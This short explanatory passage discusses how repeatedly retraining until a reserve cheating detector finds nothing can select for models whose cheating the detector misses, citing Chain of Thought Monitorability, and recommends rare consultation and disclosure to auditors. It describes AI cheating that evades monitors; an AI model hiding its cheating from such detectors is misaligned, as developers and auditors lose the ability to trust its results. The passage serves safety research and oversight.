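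A detector can influence training even if its verdicts never enter the score. Suppose a developer uses a reserve detector to find cheating, changes the training tasks, trains again, and repeats this until the detector finds nothing. The final model may have stopped cheating, or it may be the first one whose cheating the detector missed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this as possible "evolutionary pressure" across training runs. The developer can limit this pressure by consulting the detector rarely, and by telling auditors how often it did so and what it changed in response.
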